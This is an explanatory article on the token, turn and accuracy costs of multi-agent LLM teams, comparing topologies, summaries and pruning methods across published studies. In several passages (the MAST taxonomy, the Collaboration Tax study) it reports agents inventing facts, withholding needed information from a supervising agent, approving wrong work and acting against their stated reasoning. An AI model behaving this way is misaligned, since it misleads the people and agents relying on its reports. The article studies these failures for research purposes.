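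An agent can also act on information that has changed since it read it. Suppose Cedar's agent first reports growth of 30% and Alder's agent starts writing the comparison. Cedar's agent then notices the fifteen-month period and corrects its figure. Alder's agent will still name Cedar as the winner unless it checks the figure again before finishing. Checking more often reduces this risk but requires more reading.

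Agents that choose their own work may choose the same task. In the self-organizing teams, this led to idle rounds, in which agents used tokens and sent messages but completed nothing. Some agents couldn't start the task they wanted because a teammate was already doing it, and others spent the round discussing what to do next. Duplication can be worth the extra tokens when two agents deliberately check the same figure, but it is wasteful when neither knows about the other, because nobody compares the results.

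Assigning the tasks in advance prevents most of these collisions but makes the team more dependent on its slowest member. If each agent has a 5% chance of being slow in a given round, a team of ten has to wait for at least one slow agent in 40% of rounds, and a team of twenty in 64%. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* found a median gap of 2.6 seconds between the slowest agent and the average when tasks were assigned, and 1.4 seconds when agents could pick up any unfinished task. The gap grew with team size in both cases. These were short programming tasks, and an agent that spends an hour on a difficult part could hold up its team for much longer.

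Summaries reduce reading but can omit important details. Suppose Cedar's report gives revenue of $130 million for a fifteen-month period, against $100 million for the previous twelve months. A worker correctly calculates a 30% increase and reports only "revenue up 30%". Spread evenly over the fifteen months, though, $130 million is $104 million a year, an increase of only 4%. The orchestrator can't work this out from the summary and has no particular reason to ask. The risk increases with each further summary. If a caveat has a 90% chance of being kept each time, it has a 59% chance of remaining after five summaries.

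An unchecked figure such as "revenue up 30%" looks the same in a message as a checked one. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case, agents criticized each other's estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. These individual cases show that such failures happen, but not how often.

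In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied more systematically how errors get through a conversation. They split puzzles of 32 kinds in half, so that neither half was enough to find the answer, and gave each half to a different copy of the same model. They then compared the pair's score with that of one copy given the whole puzzle. Across eleven models, nearly all pairs did worse, and the weakest models lost about half of their solo score. The models could usually solve the puzzles alone, so most of the loss came from the conversation.

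In failed conversations, agents more often invented facts that were in neither half of the puzzle, failed to ask their partner for information they lacked, settled on an answer without combining the two halves, and accepted a proposed answer without working through it again. Agents in successful conversations almost never invented facts.

Sun and colleagues then added an instruction against each habit to the agents' prompts. This recovered about 38% of the lost performance (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%), although asking questions and redoing a partner's work use more tokens. The experiment covered only pairs and artificial puzzles, so it can't show whether larger teams catch more of these errors or pass them on to more agents.

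### How often teams fail in each way

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to classify the failures of working teams. It uses transcripts from seven frameworks for building teams, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, which both give agents roles in a software company. Human experts first read 150 transcripts and developed categories of failure from what they found. Several of the experts then labelled the same transcripts independently, discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions.

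The human annotators' agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then applied the categories to more than 1,600 transcripts. Its agreement with the human labels was lower, at 0.77.

The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, has 14 failure modes in three categories. The October 2025 revision of the study gives these shares:

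| Category | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting differently from one's stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
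| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

An earlier version from the same year gave 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for the three categories. The order is the same, but the shares differ too much between versions for the exact figures to be very reliable.

The percentages are shares of all labelled failures, and one run can contain several, so the 32.3% for misalignment between agents is not the share of runs that failed for that reason. The percentages also do not show how many failures came from using a team, because the study did not label matching single-agent runs for comparison. A single agent can also repeat steps, disobey its instructions or check its work badly. It can also act differently from its stated reasoning, which is the most common failure mode under "misalignment between agents".

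Withholding information makes up less than 1% of the labels, but it can make a run fail. In one example from Cemri and colleagues, an agent in charge of a phone app had information about the username format the app required but did not share it with the supervising agent. The supervising agent kept sending the wrong login details without asking what was wrong, and the task failed after several attempts. This mode may be more common than its share of the labels suggests, because a reader of the transcript can spot it only by knowing what information the agent had.

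The runs also come from older models. *ToMAS* (2026), which turns some of these failures into test questions, lists GPT-4o and CodeLlama among the models in the public dataset. In August 2026, the dataset still consisted of 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to newer models carrying out investigations. Incorrect checking most clearly distinguished failed runs from successful ones. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because an agent that approves a wrong answer has checked it incorrectly. A labelled failure does not always spoil the result, since half of the successful GPT-OSS-120B runs also contained an incorrect check.

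The mix of failures also depends on how the team shares information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that act for different people and keep private information. Three MAST modes (repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation) do not arise there because they require a shared process. Together they account for about a fifth of the failures in MAST. But other problems get worse, including failing to ask for clarification, and new ones appear, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability.

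Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair one of the systems, ChatDev, which succeeded on 25.0% of a set of small programming tasks. With the same underlying model, clearer role instructions raised the success rate to 34.4%, and a workflow that returned to earlier stages until a reviewing agent approved the result raised it to 40.6%. Better organization therefore prevented some failures, but the team still failed on more than half of the tasks.

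## How does orchestration reduce the cost?

Orchestration can reduce the number of agents that read each message, shorten messages, or start fewer agents. In a large team, limiting the number of readers usually saves the most tokens. When 100 agents in a full mesh each write one 500-token message, the team reads 4.95 million tokens. Sending all messages through one orchestrator cuts this to about 100,000, but the orchestrator reads half of those tokens itself.

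### Stars and trees

In a star of 100 workers, the orchestrator sends each worker a 500-token brief and gets back a 500-token report. Together, the workers read 50,000 tokens of briefs, and the orchestrator reads 50,000 tokens of reports. For *n* workers and messages of *m* tokens, the total is 2*nm* tokens, so doubling the team doubles the reading instead of quadrupling it.

Every message in a star has only one reader, so the team writes as many tokens as it reads, and writing becomes the larger expense. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, one round of the star costs $0.40 for reading and $2.00 for writing, while one round of the full mesh costs $19.80 for reading and $1.00 for writing. The star therefore cuts the reading cost by a factor of nearly 50 but the total cost by a factor of about nine.

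The orchestrator still reads about as much as each agent in the full mesh did. The briefs it writes also stay in its history, which grows by 100,000 tokens per round and fills a 200,000-token context window in two rounds.

A tree spreads this load. Suppose the orchestrator briefs ten managers, and each manager briefs ten workers. The managers read 5,000 tokens of briefs and the workers read 50,000. The managers then read 50,000 tokens of reports from the workers, and the orchestrator reads 5,000 from the managers. The total is 110,000 tokens, slightly more than in the star, but no agent reads more than 5,500.

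Extra levels add little to the total reading if each manager has many agents below it. With *b* agents below each manager, a tree of any depth needs at most *b*/(*b* − 1) times as much reading as a star. This limit is 11% more reading when *b* is ten and twice as much when *b* is two. Each level also adds a delay, because messages have to pass through it in both directions.

Keeping the orchestrator's reading load small also depends on the managers shortening the reports they receive. Each manager reads 5,000 tokens of reports and sends the orchestrator 500. If the managers forwarded everything, the orchestrator would again have to read 50,000 tokens, and the team's total would rise to 155,000.

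### What central control costs

If the orchestrator in a star misunderstands the task, every brief is wrong, and if it crashes, the whole team stops. In the tree, a manager that crashes cuts off only its ten workers, but the agent at the top is still a single point of failure.

Workers also wait while the orchestrator reads their reports and writes new briefs. If they work for 15 minutes and then wait for 5, they are idle a quarter of the time. The orchestrator could brief each worker as soon as that worker reports, but it would then have fewer results to plan with.

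Contact between workers becomes slower and less reliable. If a worker needs a fact from a worker in another branch of the tree, the fact has to go up through one manager to the orchestrator and down through another manager. That takes four messages instead of one, and any of the three agents in between may leave something out.

An orchestrator also needs to know what each worker can do. Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* that this is often unrealistic, because the workers' knowledge is incomplete and changes as they work. If workers have overlapping expertise, the orchestrator may have no clear way to choose between them.

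Topologies with fewer links can also be less accurate. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compared arrangements of five GPT-4 agents on six benchmarks of exam questions, arithmetic and short programs. The star averaged 82.1%, the tree 83.4% and the full mesh 86.6%. A single agent scored 81.7%, or 83.7% when told to reason step by step. These questions were short enough for one agent to handle, so the star and tree had little reading to divide among agents. The results are therefore weak evidence about tasks that are too large for one context window.

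### Splitting a task where its parts depend on each other least

Forbidding two agents to talk does no harm if neither needs anything from the other. An orchestrator can reduce what agents need from each other by dividing the task where the connections between its parts are weakest, so that closely connected parts go to the same agent.

Suppose that, in the annual-report task, interpreting each company's revenue requires five facts from the notes to its accounts, and comparing the companies requires one shared definition of revenue. If each agent gets one company, all fifteen facts stay with the agents that need them. The orchestrator can put the definition in every brief, so the agents don't need to talk to each other.

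Now suppose the orchestrator divides the same work by type, so that one agent collects the revenue figures, another reads the notes and a third calculates the growth rates. All fifteen facts then have to pass between agents, including the important one, that Cedar's figures cover fifteen months. The team has the same three agents and the same links, but many more chances to lose that fact.

Salemi and colleagues divided work this way to answer questions that required finding the right data among many files. They had a language model group the files by name and gave each group to one agent. For example, all the files from the US National Interagency Fire Center went to the same agent, which studied their structure before any questions arrived.

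An orchestrator cannot always identify the weakest dependencies in advance. In Destefanis and Aste's invoice calculation, for example, no agent was responsible for the rounding rule. An orchestrator can prevent this by setting such rules in the briefs, but only if it identifies the need for them. If every part of a task depends heavily on every other, there is no good place to divide it, and one agent may work better.

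### Fixed sequences and stages

Many teams work in a fixed order, with each agent handing its result to the next. If each agent reads only the message before its own, a chain of 100 agents reads 49,500 tokens. This is slow because only one agent works at a time, and an early mistake can affect everything after it.

A directed graph of stages allows some parallel work. For example, three agents could read the annual reports at the same time, and a fourth could compare them once all three had finished. Messages normally go only forward, but the designer can add loops that return faulty work to an earlier stage.

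Much of the saving disappears if each agent reads everything written before its turn. The second agent reads one message, the third reads two, and the hundredth reads 99. Together they read 2.475 million tokens, half as many as agents in a full mesh would read.

| Arrangement of 100 agents or workers, 500-token messages | Tokens read in all | Most read by one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 4,950,000 | 49,500 |
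| Chain, each reads all earlier messages | 2,475,000 | 49,500 |
| Tree with ten managers | 110,000 | 5,500 |
| Star | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Chain, each reads only the previous message | 49,500 | 500 |

The longer history doesn't necessarily help. In *What Should Agents Say?*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested both kinds of chain with four agents (a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver) and three sizes of the Qwen3 model. On questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, the chains that passed on only the latest message scored 2.5 to 6.1 percentage points higher on average. They also used fewer tokens with two of the three model sizes.

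### Shared boards, task lists and files

Agents can leave their work where others can find it instead of sending messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists shared documents, code repositories, document comments and task queues as ways to do this. It calls the method stigmergy, a term for how ants coordinate by leaving scent trails. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* traces the method's use in computing to Linda, a 1985 system in which programs exchanged data through a shared space without having to name each other.

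A shared board saves tokens when each agent needs only a few of the items on it. Suppose 100 agents each post a 500-token report, and each needs five of the others' reports. Together they read 250,000 tokens of reports. To find the right ones, each agent also reads a list of 100 ten-token titles, which adds 1,000 tokens per agent, or 100,000 for the team. The total of 350,000 tokens is about 7% of what a full mesh reads, but more than what a star reads.

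The software loses this saving if it keeps sending the whole board to every agent. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) gives the example of five agents working for fifty steps with an 8,192-token plan. Sending every agent the plan at every step takes 2,048,000 tokens. If the plan changes five times and each agent fetches it once at the start and again after each change, the total falls to 245,760.

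Parakhin borrows this method from computer processors, which keep local copies of data and are notified when a copy goes out of date. In simulations with four agents, it saved 95% of the tokens when the document changed in 5% of the steps, and 84% when it changed in half of them. The simulations did not run real language models, and the figures cover only the text that the software sends, not the agents' later rereading of it.

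Designers of robot teams use a similar rule. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe "event-triggered" communication, in which an agent transmits only when its state or surroundings change. LLM teams can also save tokens by not running agents that have nothing to do. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that five-agent teams reviewing code in production used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per review, and that 29% to 38% of these were text read by agents that did not act on it.

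A board can also remove the need for the orchestrator to know what each agent can do. In Salemi and colleagues' system, the main agent posts a request and the helpers decide whether they can answer it. Their answers go to a separate board that only the main agent reads, so the helpers don't influence one another. The system solved 13% to 57% more tasks than the best competing system on three data-science benchmarks. But every helper has to read every request, so a 500-token request to 100 helpers uses 50,000 input tokens, even if only one helper answers.

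Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, used a language model to choose which agents should act in each round, based on what was on the shared blackboard. A "cleaner" agent removed useless or repeated messages. Their system used the second-fewest tokens of the teams they compared on a mathematics benchmark. But it solved 72.8% of the problems, while a single agent using the better of the team's two models solved 76.4%. When every agent used that model, the team solved 78.6%.

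Sharing files and boards creates problems that messages do not. *EffGen* (2026) lists a lack of isolation between agents and race conditions, in which the result depends on which agent writes first. For example, agents may overwrite each other's files. Parakhin's protocol addresses race conditions by letting only one agent at a time change a document and numbering the versions. It also limits how many steps an agent may work from an outdated copy. These rules prevent lost changes, but agents may have to wait their turn to write.

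### Summaries in place of transcripts

An agent may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool calls to produce a result that fits in a paragraph. If it passes on only a summary, every agent that uses the result has fewer tokens to read, but the summary has to include what those agents need.

Huang and colleagues compared five kinds of message: the agent's full output, output from a model with its long reasoning turned off, the conclusion alone, a brief summary, and the agent's work product alone, such as a plan or critique. They tested these in the four-agent chain and in pairs of agents that each held half the evidence for a question.

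Sending the full output used the most tokens in the chain and was never the best choice there. Sending only conclusions worked fairly well in the chain, where the next agent could tell from the sender's role how to use them, but much less well in the pairs, where each agent needed the evidence behind its partner's conclusion. Brief summaries did well in some tests with the smallest model but did worse than simpler methods with the larger ones. Sending only the work product often gave the most accurate answers in the pairs, but used about three times as many tokens as other methods because, without the surrounding text, the agents had fewer cues that the conversation was finished and kept going.

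Huang and colleagues used these results to design a message format with three fields: the action taken or needed next, the evidence behind it, and the result. In the annual-report task, Cedar's worker might write that it had compared the two latest reports, that the newer one covered fifteen months, and that revenue had risen from $100 million to $130 million. The orchestrator could then see that the figures were not comparable. The format doesn't guarantee this, because the worker must still recognize that the period's length matters.

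The format reduced token use by 38.7% on average compared with three other ways of communicating, and it usually matched or exceeded their accuracy. Leaving out the action and the evidence lowered the score on one test from 69.9 to 64.3 and increased token use by 13%, because the agents talked more to make up for the missing information.

Huang and colleagues also applied the format to the histories of two coding agents, OpenHands and SWE-agent, and tested each on 500 real software problems. OpenHands solved 115 problems, up from 97, and used 10% fewer tokens per solved problem. SWE-agent solved 121, down from 128, but read half as many tokens. Both differences in problems solved could be due to chance. SWE-agent's token saving is much clearer, but it comes from shortening a single agent's history, so it is not evidence about communication within a team.

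### Four team sizes on the same benchmark

Sander and colleagues combined a fixed sequence with summaries and tested how the result scales. They based their design on four principles from earlier research. The first, simplicity, means adding agents only when tests show a need. The second, elastic feedback, lets agents decide during a run whether the work needs another correction. The third is a sequential workflow with optional loops, so easy tasks can take the shortest path and difficult ones can return to an earlier stage. The fourth is communication through summaries.

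After posting its summary to the common chat, each agent chooses the next agent from at most three candidates, and the chosen agent reads the whole chat. Each agent's reading therefore grows in proportion to the number of summaries, while the team's total reading grows with the square of that number. Seven agents that each act once read only 21 summaries in total, so the difference is small at the sizes tested.

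The tests used Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, such as setting up a server or repairing software. A task counts as solved only if the result passes every automatic check. The smallest team had a solver, a tester that could send work back, and a summarizer. The team of five added an explorer, which examined the system first, and an approver, which made a final check. The team of seven also separated planning from solving and added an agent to refine the result.

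| Model | Agents | Tasks solved | Extra tokens written, as a multiple of the single agent's | Share of its solved tasks that the system solved in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1 | 29.6% | – | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 | 34.1% | 1.0 | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 34.8% | 1.4 | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7 | 31.5% | 3.2 | 46% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1 | 9.7% | – | 11% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3 | 9.0% | 1.1 | 11% |
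| GPT-5-nano | 5 | 10.5% | 1.6 | 5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7 | 10.5% | 3.4 | 5% |

Resource use grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. The team of seven generated about four times as many tokens as the single agent, and the number of model calls and the running time also rose steadily.

With GPT-5-mini, accuracy peaked at five agents, although most of the improvement came from going from one agent to three. The benchmark's time limits partly caused the decline at seven. The single agent ran out of time about 3 times per run, compared with 50 times for the team of seven. A longer limit might have moved the peak.

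The improvement was smaller when Sander and colleagues counted the share of individual checks passed. The single agent passed 51.4%, the team of five 54.3% and the team of seven 51.8%. The gain may be smaller because the teams mainly finished tasks that the single agent had nearly completed. The teams also wrote at least twice as many tokens as the single agent, so some of their advantage may come from the extra computing.

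Enlarging the team barely improved the results of the weaker GPT-5-nano but raised its running cost just as much. Replacing the model had a far larger effect than adding agents. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the team of five solved 71.5% of the tasks. This put it in the middle of the public ranking of systems that use that model, so its organization gave it no obvious advantage.

For every system, fewer than half of the tasks it solved at least once were solved in all of its runs. The number of runs varied from three to five, and solving a task in all five runs is harder than in all three, so small differences in the last column mean little. Sander and colleagues suggest that later agents tend to accept an earlier agent's interpretation of the task, even when it is subtly wrong. In the team of five with GPT-5-mini, 70% of attempts used no loop, and the approver sent work back in only 19 of 257 attempts.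 Sander and colleagues recommend telling the checking agents to look actively for faults, but they did not test whether this helps.

### Removing links that do not help

A designer can start with many links and remove the least useful, instead of choosing a topology in advance. Zhang and colleagues first showed that some links are dispensable by randomly cutting links between four GPT-3.5 agents in a full mesh. Removing 10% to 30% of the links improved performance on multiple-choice questions by up to 2.83%.

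AgentPrune chooses which links to remove less randomly. It gives every link a weight and runs the team on a few questions with different selections of links. It raises the weights of links that appear in successful runs, while a mathematical penalty favours simpler patterns. It then removes the lowest-weighted links once and uses the rest for all later questions. The links include those between rounds, which determine whose earlier messages an agent sees.

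Zhang and colleagues added AgentPrune to two existing frameworks, AutoGen and GPTSwarm, and reduced the number of tokens read by 28.1% to 72.8%. Accuracy rose slightly in five of six tests and fell by 0.9 points in the other. The cost fell by a smaller percentage than the number of tokens read. In a programming test with GPTSwarm, the agents read 73% fewer tokens, but the cost fell by 48%, from $57.49 to $29.80, because they still had to write their answers.

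The trial runs also use tokens, so pruning reduces total token use only if the team answers enough similar questions afterwards. If the trials use a million tokens and pruning then saves 5,000 per question, the team has to answer 200 questions to save as many tokens as the trials used.

*AgentDropout* (2025) removes whole agents as well as links. With Llama 3 8B, its teams read an average of 3.3 million tokens per benchmark, 30% fewer than the unpruned team's 4.7 million and also fewer than AgentPrune's 4.2 million. A single agent reasoning step by step read only 76,000, so the AgentDropout team still read 43 times as much.

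Other methods design a new pattern for each question. *G-Designer* (2024) represents the agents and the question as points in a network, and a neural network predicts which agents to link. An easy question can get fewer links than a hard one. *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains* (2026) points out that many such methods search from scratch for every question, which uses time and tokens. It proposes learning a good starting pattern that carries over between subjects.

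Easy questions make poor training material. *Graph-GRPO* (2026) describes questions on which every pattern of links between agents leads to the right answer, from a simple chain to a dense network. All the patterns then get the same reward, even those with useless links, so the reward doesn't show which links mattered. *CONCAT* (2026) is meant to avoid training for each kind of task by forming teams according to how far the agents agree and how confident they are.

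Learned patterns still contain unnecessary links. In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) removed one link at a time, ran the team again, and measured whether the answer got worse and whether repeated runs gave more varied answers. They then trained a program to predict which links a new team could do without, to avoid repeating the tests for that team.

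This reduced token use by 20.1% to 25.6% for four existing methods, including G-Designer and AgentPrune. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.1 points, although it fell in 7 of the 24 combinations of method and benchmark. Most random cuts to G-Designer's patterns made performance worse, so the choice of links matters more once a method has removed the clearly unnecessary ones.

Li and colleagues also compared their teams with a single agent that answered each question several times and took the most common answer. Their best team averaged 90.7% and the single agent reached 88.8%. One of the four pruned teams scored slightly below the single agent. The main tests used a small model, Qwen3-8B, on short questions, so pruning may matter more on long tasks.

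Two other papers report savings. *GoAgent* (2026) links groups of agents instead of individuals. It used 17% fewer tokens than the best earlier method and about as many as a simple tree. A benchmark of exam questions cost $1.29 to run with *HieraMAS* (2026) and $4.23 with a full mesh. HieraMAS also had higher average accuracy across three benchmarks, at 94.6% compared with 92.8%. It chooses the models that its agents use as well as the links, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

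### Deciding at run time how many agents to start

Even a well-pruned team is wasteful if one agent could have done the job. An orchestrator can instead read the task, estimate how many parts can be done separately, and start that many workers. When they report back, it can start more workers or finish.

Suppose a team of ten uses 100,000 tokens per task, one agent uses 10,000, and one agent is enough for 80% of tasks. An orchestrator that uses 2,000 tokens per task to choose correctly between them brings the average down to 30,000. If it also sends a quarter of the easy tasks to the team by mistake, the average rises to 48,000, which is still less than half the 100,000 tokens of always using the team. Sending a hard task to a single agent may be a more serious mistake, because the agent might return a wrong answer without any sign that it needed help.

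The orchestrator may also have to choose which agents to use. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) show in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* that this helps only if the agents differ in performance or cost. They measure the possible benefit by dividing the accuracy of always choosing the best agent by the accuracy of choosing at random.

Suppose one agent gets 90% of mathematics questions and 60% of law questions right, another has the opposite scores, and the two subjects are equally common. Choosing the better agent for each question gives 90% accuracy and choosing at random gives 75%, so the ratio of the two accuracies is 1.2. For two identical agents the ratio is 1, and tokens used to choose between them are wasted. Many LLM teams consist of copies of one model, which differ only if they have different instructions, tools or information.

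To include cost, Bhatt and colleagues divide an agent's expected accuracy by its price and choose the agent with the highest result. This can favour a cheap agent too strongly. An agent that is right 70% of the time for 1 cent beats one that is right 90% of the time for 10 cents, even if a wrong answer would cost the user far more than 9 cents. An orchestrator that chooses this way needs to count the cost of both mistakes and tokens.

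## How much coordination overhead have controlled experiments measured?

Coordination overhead is the extra turns, tokens or time a team uses compared with one agent on the same task. Kim and colleagues found that teams of three or four agents took 58% to 515% more turns than a single agent, depending on the arrangement. Two other experiments, one with up to 5 agents and one with up to 32, measured time and tokens. In all three, teams usually used more in total than one agent, but the experiments do not support a general rule for how fast the overhead grows.

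### Turns in five arrangements

Kim and colleagues tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks: web research, financial analysis, crafting in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. They began with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the first four benchmarks, which gave 180 configurations of model, arrangement and benchmark. A later revision added the other two benchmarks, bringing the total to 260. All arrangements used the same tools and task instructions. The independent and decentralized teams had three agents each, while the centralized team had three workers and an orchestrator.

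| Measure | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | – | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Messages per turn | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Success per 1,000 tokens | 67.7 | 42.4 | 23.9 | 21.5 | 13.6 |

The overhead row gives a team's extra turns as a percentage of the turns one agent took. A decentralized team took 26.1 turns, 18.9 more than the single agent's 7.2, so its overhead was 263%. This measures work rather than delay, because three agents can take their turns at the same time.

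On average, teams gained very little from the extra turns. The decentralized teams solved 1.1 percentage points more tasks than the single agent, and the other teams solved fewer. A single agent used about 15 turns for every task it solved, compared with 55 for a decentralized team and 98 for a hybrid team. These averages include some benchmarks where teams did much better than one agent and others where they did much worse.

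Messages account for only part of the overhead. Multiplying messages per turn by the number of turns gives about 10.7 messages per task for the decentralized teams, 10.8 for the centralized teams and 10.6 for the hybrid teams. The hybrid teams took 17 more turns than the centralized teams but sent about the same number of messages.

### Were the budgets equal?

A fair comparison gives the team and the single agent the same resources. Kim and colleagues describe their configurations as matched, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but the figures in the table imply that a hybrid team used almost five times as many tokens as a single agent. Success per token differs fivefold between arrangements, while the success rate differs by less than 30% between the best and worst. If every arrangement had used the same number of tokens, both measures would have varied by the same proportion.

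The matched budget may have covered only the agents' reasoning and excluded messages and tool results. The unit in the table can't be right, since 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens would mean solving a task about every 15 tokens. The ratios between arrangements may still be correct.

The step limits were unequal too. A single agent could take at most 10 steps per task. A decentralized team could take 27 (three agents, three rounds, three steps each), and the workers in a centralized team could take 45. The teams therefore had more room to work than the single agent, which makes their failure to solve many more tasks more striking. It also means that the overhead figures partly reflect the limits that the researchers chose. The decentralized teams' average of 26.1 turns is just below their limit of 27, so a limit of two rounds would probably have produced a much lower overhead. (The match is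 not exact. The reported spread of 7.5 turns around that average implies that some runs went over 27, so the turn count may include something that the limit does not.)

### A formula for turns

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns *T* taken by *n* agents:

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

Turns would grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents if the exponent were 1, and roughly with the square of that number if it were 2. The exponent is 1.724, so doubling *n* + 0.5 multiplies the turns by 3.3. The table compares the formula with the measured averages, counting the orchestrator as an agent.

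| Agents | Turns from the formula | Measured turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 7.2 (single agent) |
| 3 | 23.6 | 11.4 (independent), 26.1 (decentralized) |
| 4 | 36.4 | 27.7 (centralized), 44.3 (hybrid) |
| 6 | 69 | – |
| 10 | 157 | – |

The reported fit has an *R*² of 0.974, where 1 would mean the formula accounts for all the variation. Against the five averages in the table, however, *R*² is only about 0.66. The formula gives twice as many turns as the independent teams took.

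A larger problem is that going from three agents to four in this data also means adding an orchestrator, so the formula can't separate the effect of one more agent from the effect of a different organization. The two kinds of three-agent team differ by a factor of 2.3, and the two kinds of four-agent team by a factor of 1.6, both larger than the factor of 1.5 that the formula attributes to the fourth agent.

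The figure of 157 turns for ten agents is extrapolated from these small teams. Kim and colleagues give it a 95% interval of 143 to 172, but that interval covers only the uncertainty in the exponent, not the possibility that larger teams follow a different curve. The experiment's rules would have kept a decentralized team from reaching 157 turns, since ten agents could take at most 90 if each still had three rounds of three steps.

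Kim and colleagues also conclude from the formula that teams meet a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents, because a fixed budget leaves each agent too little room to reason. Their own tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro in teams of three, five, seven and nine do not fit this conclusion well. Flash did best with seven agents and got worse with nine. Decentralized teams of Pro, the stronger model, peaked at a smaller size, and its centralized teams gained little beyond five. Two models are too few to establish a typical best size, but the Flash result shows that three or four agents is not a general limit.

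### Do team size and overhead predict success?

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that estimates each factor's separate contribution, to find out which factors are associated with better performance. The factors included the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single-agent score on the same benchmark, the number of agents, and coordination measures such as overhead and messages per turn.

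Neither the number of agents nor the overhead had a statistically significant effect of its own. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of agents (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a change in success of +4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −7.4 to +15.5). The estimate for overhead was +1.1 points (interval −3.3 to +5.6).

These results don't rule out harm from team size or overhead, because the intervals are wide enough to include effects that would matter in practice, and the main data contain no team of more than four. The equation also uses only one overhead value for each arrangement. Every centralized team is assigned 285%, whatever its model and benchmark, so the equation can't show whether centralized teams did worse on tasks where they needed more turns.

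The effect of adding agents may also differ between tasks. In the regression, adding agents is estimated to help less when a single agent does better alone. An overall effect near zero could therefore combine gains on hard tasks with losses on easy ones. Kim and colleagues place the turning point at a single-agent score of about 45%, though in the journal version they treat this as a practical rule and not a universal principle.

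The coordination measurements add little to the equation's predictions. A version using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an *R*² of 0.360 on configurations left out of the fitting. The full equation, with 16 more parameters, reached 0.373. The Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, was better for a version with 10 parameters than for the full 20. The full equation also became less accurate as the study added benchmarks. Kim and colleagues had reported an *R*² of 0.513 in January 2026, when the study covered four.

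The equation is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores, and it picked the best arrangement for 87% of configurations not used to fit it. It did less well on three newer models that Kim and colleagues tested on web research. For each model, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best and solve 56% of tasks. The hybrid teams solved 39%, 44% and 40%, and another arrangement did better every time. Kim and colleagues say this is partly because the equation doesn't capture how much overhead hurts hybrid teams.

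### Why error amplification is 17.2 or 1.2

The study reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams, compared with 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized ones. In the January summary, Kim and colleagues define error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. A reader could take the 17.2 to mean that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent.

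The success rates rule this out. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 1.9 times as often. The independent teams failed on 63.0%, 1.2 times the single agent's rate. For the other three arrangements, the ratio is between 0.98 and 1.03.

The ratio of 1.2 compares failed tasks, while the ratio of 17.2 comes from the execution traces, the records of everything the agents wrote and did. A trace can contain many errors and still end in one wrong answer, or in a correct one. For example, if Cedar's agent in the annual-report task overlooks the fifteen-month period and repeats the inflated growth figure in six later steps, an error count based on the trace could rise by seven. The user would receive only one wrong answer, or none if another agent caught the mistake before the end.

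As a third measure, Kim and colleagues checked the factual claims in the agents' work. Teams in which agents could check one another made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than the single agent. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4%, where numbers are easy to verify. Independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than the single agent. A centralized team therefore amplifies errors 4.4 times by the trace measure, reduces them by the factual measure, and leaves the failure rate almost unchanged.

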